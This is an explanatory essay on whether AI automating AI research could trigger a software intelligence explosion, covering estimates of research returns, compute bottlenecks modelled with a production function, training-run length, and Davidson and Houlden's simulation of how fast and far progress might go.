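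These figures measure efficiency and leave out much of what makes new AI systems more useful. Adjusting for that, Forethought put r at about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the past gains came while hardware was growing quickly.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, went through the adjustments one at a time.

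| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces abler models | 2.8 |
| Gains after the main training run, such as better tools and prompts | 4 |
| Less growth in hardware for experiments | 3 |
| No larger machines that make new kinds of algorithm useful | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, and the final estimate of r is sensitive to them. The first adjustment doubles r, but small machine-learning experiments suggested a multiplier of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, these multipliers would give final estimates of 1.0 and 1.5. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives only a 58 percent chance that r is above 1.

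In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with people who predict an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's Law continued only because of an enormous increase in spending and staff.

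But ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Research effort grew eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, which puts r at about 5. Forethought reports the same figure for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. So in Thorstad's computing example, research productivity fell steeply, but returns would still have been easily high enough for an explosion if chips could have done the research themselves. Drug approvals are hard to convert into a value of r because they count new products, not doublings.

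Thorstad's other point, that an explosion needs high returns to last while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude, is harder to answer. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Similarly, an r of 1.2 measured today is weak evidence of what r will be after another ten doublings.

### Why experiments need hardware

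The simple formula counts only thinking as research effort, but researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the METR economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much hardware for experiments.

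Economists describe such a situation with a production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour (human or AI), and α sets how much weight computing power has. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so Y can't rise above α^(1/ρ)K. The table uses α = 0.5 and K = 1, and gives speeds relative to today's.

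| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |

The value of ρ hardly matters when the amount of extra labour is modest, but it matters more than anything else in the formula when the amount is large.

### Epoch AI's case for a tight limit

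Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) quotes Epoch AI's argument. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy, where labour and equipment usually complement each other. One study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold if ρ were near that value.

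Davidson calculated that unlimited labour would then make progress at most about six times as fast as today, but he could not see where the tenfold figure came from. The production function may explain it. Acceleration depends on how much an extra 1 percent of labour adds to the speed of progress. When labour and hardware are in balance, it adds half a percent. As labour grows relative to hardware, it adds less, and r falls in proportion. If r starts at 1.2 and ρ is −0.4, r drops below 1 and acceleration stops once labour has grown 2.3-fold. For any starting r up to about 1.75, this happens before labour has grown tenfold, so Epoch AI's claim is reasonable if manufacturing is a good guide.

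Davidson's main reply is that the economic studies are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. The studies he discusses cover cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Studies over longer periods find weaker limits, possibly because companies eventually reorganize their work around whichever input is plentiful, which AI researchers could do in weeks.

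He also argues that research needs experiments, not chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If large experiments become the bottleneck, AI could still make progress by working on prompts, tools and short training runs, which use less hardware.

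Another problem with the production function is that it treats both inputs alike. The computing power used for training has grown much faster than the staff of AI companies. If the two inputs were strong complements, the extra chips should have become nearly useless by now for lack of people to use them. Yet companies keep buying chips, and they also pay researchers very high salaries. A sceptic can defend the formula by letting K stand for the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, since that number has not grown rapidly. Davidson answers that it has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, and that algorithms have kept improving anyway.

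Finally, he finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would hit a ceiling below a tenfold speed-up, given everything they could do to choose better experiments, remove bugs and stop failing runs early. Davidson and Houlden mention a thought experiment that supports this. If a company had 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly, its progress would presumably be far slower, so it would be odd if a change in the other direction made little difference. That could still happen if the company already had roughly as much labour as its hardware could use, and researchers' constant requests for more chips may be evidence that their company is in this position.

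Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and he thinks hardware would probably not block the early stages of an explosion if so. He is right about speed but too optimistic about acceleration. If labour jumps 900-fold when AI takes over research, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and ρ is −0.2, progress would be about ten times as fast as before. But an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.5, so each doubling would take longer than the last from the start. Progress would accelerate from that point only if r had started above about 2.5. Davidson's overall estimate is compatible with this, since he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 100,000 in less than a year.

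### Can labour replace computing power?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure ρ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared what researchers and computing power cost with how much of each the companies used.

They express the answer as the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for computing power and speed has no ceiling. If σ is below 1, speed has a ceiling, and an explosion in their model requires ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that even a fixed group of human researchers would set one off. They consider that fairly implausible.

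The two versions of the model gave opposite answers. When research hardware was measured in raw calculations, σ was 2.58, and labour looked like a very good substitute for hardware. When it was measured in experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

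The disagreement comes from how the price of computing is measured. Suppose that a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models become a hundred times bigger. A frontier-sized experiment then costs ten times as much. Over the period, AI companies spent a growing share of their research money on hardware and a shrinking share on wages. If they were buying calculations, hardware's share grew as its price fell, which is evidence that they were substituting computing power for labor. But if they were buying frontier experiments, the share grew because the price rose and they couldn't easily use labor instead, which is evidence against substitution.

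The data can't show which description is better. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research hardware, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in the same year implies about nine times as much for research as for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would change σ only if the true ratio shifted over the years. Whitfill and Wu warn that the assumption is especially risky for the second version, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. If companies ran fewer experiments when the price went up, the data would not show it.

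Less direct evidence suggests a looser limit. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers surveyed for the forecast *AI 2027* estimated that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their work by about 40 percent. If each further tenfold cut slowed it by another 40 percent, a researcher with a thousandth of the hardware would work at about a fifth of the normal speed. A thousand researchers sharing one person's chips would then still do about 200 times as much as that person, before allowing for duplicated work. But no researcher has worked with so little computing power, and a cut of that size might make some experiments impossible.

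Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Using AI labour in place of people would make the trial cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the hardware, or both.

### How long does training take?

Even with plenty of hardware for experiments, a company that wants a better model usually has to train one, and the largest training runs last for months. Suppose that every run takes two months and each new model is twice as efficient as the last. After a year, software would be 64 times as efficient, but progress wouldn't accelerate while training time stayed fixed, because each doubling would still take two months.

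Forethought expects training to get shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can use a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model. It can also make some improvements without retraining, through better tools or short adjustments to an existing model.

Shortening training runs uses up part of each gain that would otherwise go into ability. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of this by requiring the length of a training run to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. In a typical case, software had to double six times instead of five before the pace doubled. This changed the chances they calculated for very rapid progress by no more than a couple of percentage points. They assumed that training can keep getting shorter. If some important abilities could only come from long runs, the delay would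 be more serious.

### How fast and how far would progress go?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can do all the work of AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives the 900-fold increase in labour. They estimate that this would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They expect a speed-up smaller than 900-fold because experiments still need hardware and many researchers working at once get in one another's way. They based the estimate partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20.

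The same obstacles weaken the feedback afterwards. In the simulation, doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast, so each doubling of software takes 2^(0.3(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 3 percent less time than the one before, compared with 11 percent less in the simple formula. The simulation fixes ρ at 0, so hardware slows progress but never caps its speed.

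Software also has a limit, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. Davidson and Houlden put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated research system. They start by guessing that training such a system would take about 10,000 times as much calculation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. They then list ways to improve on the brain, such as better teaching material, more data and learning rules that biology can't use. They say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

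With the median values, their procedure gives a surprisingly undramatic explosion. Software doubles every three months at the recent pace they assume, and every 11 days once AI takes over, an eightfold jump in speed. The doubling time falls slightly, to just under 10 days, then lengthens as r drops below 1, reaching about a month by the end of the first year. By then software has doubled 26 times, which would have taken six and a half years at the old rate. Nearly all of this progress comes from the initial jump. A constant pace of one doubling every 11 days would have produced about 32 doublings.

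The outcomes vary widely across thousands of possible combinations of values. The table gives the chances in terms of total AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to hardware.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60 percent | about 40 percent |
| 10 years or more | about 20 percent | about 10 percent |

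Davidson and Houlden believe that 30 years of progress in a single year would require a completely new kind of AI, or room for software to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that earlier, weaker AIs may have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, but a version of the simulation with a gradual build-up gave broadly the same results. Neither version tests the assumption about ρ, so the figures are best read as the chances if Epoch AI is wrong that there is a tight limit.

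### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether present AI systems already meet the condition for progress that accelerates without more people or hardware. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to be greater than 1:

- **Returns to research:** how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They set this at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had been roughly tripling every year.
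- **Ability from efficiency:** how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used, as algorithms improve. They set this at 6.5, a figure estimated from the effect of training compute.
- **Research from ability:** how much research effort increases with each extra point. Almost no direct evidence exists.

The missing quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15 percent.

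For comparison, the team used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. That is below the threshold of 15 percent, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Even 9 percent is probably too high, since people tend to overstate such gains and engineering is only one part of research.

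The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. If research effort still triples each year, that lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the engineers' estimate of 9 percent. If efficiency triples but research effort has been growing fivefold, the threshold rises to more than 22 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than the calculation assumes. The 9 percent is also an average over a period when AI was quickly becoming more useful to researchers, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

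All of this concerns AI that helps people, whereas the earlier estimates assume that AI has replaced them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, models the transition from one to the other. It divides research into many necessary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better software gets more AI research out of each unit of computing power and also shrinks the share of tasks that still need a person. With the first effect alone, the extra AI labour would mostly go to tasks that AI can already do, so the second effect has to be strong enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. The model deliberately leaves out limits on hardware for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether those limits would stop an explosion.

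Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of building a model than at others. This could produce a growth spurt that later ends, because the parts AI can't improve would limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts are also close to their natural limits. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI that rewrites it.
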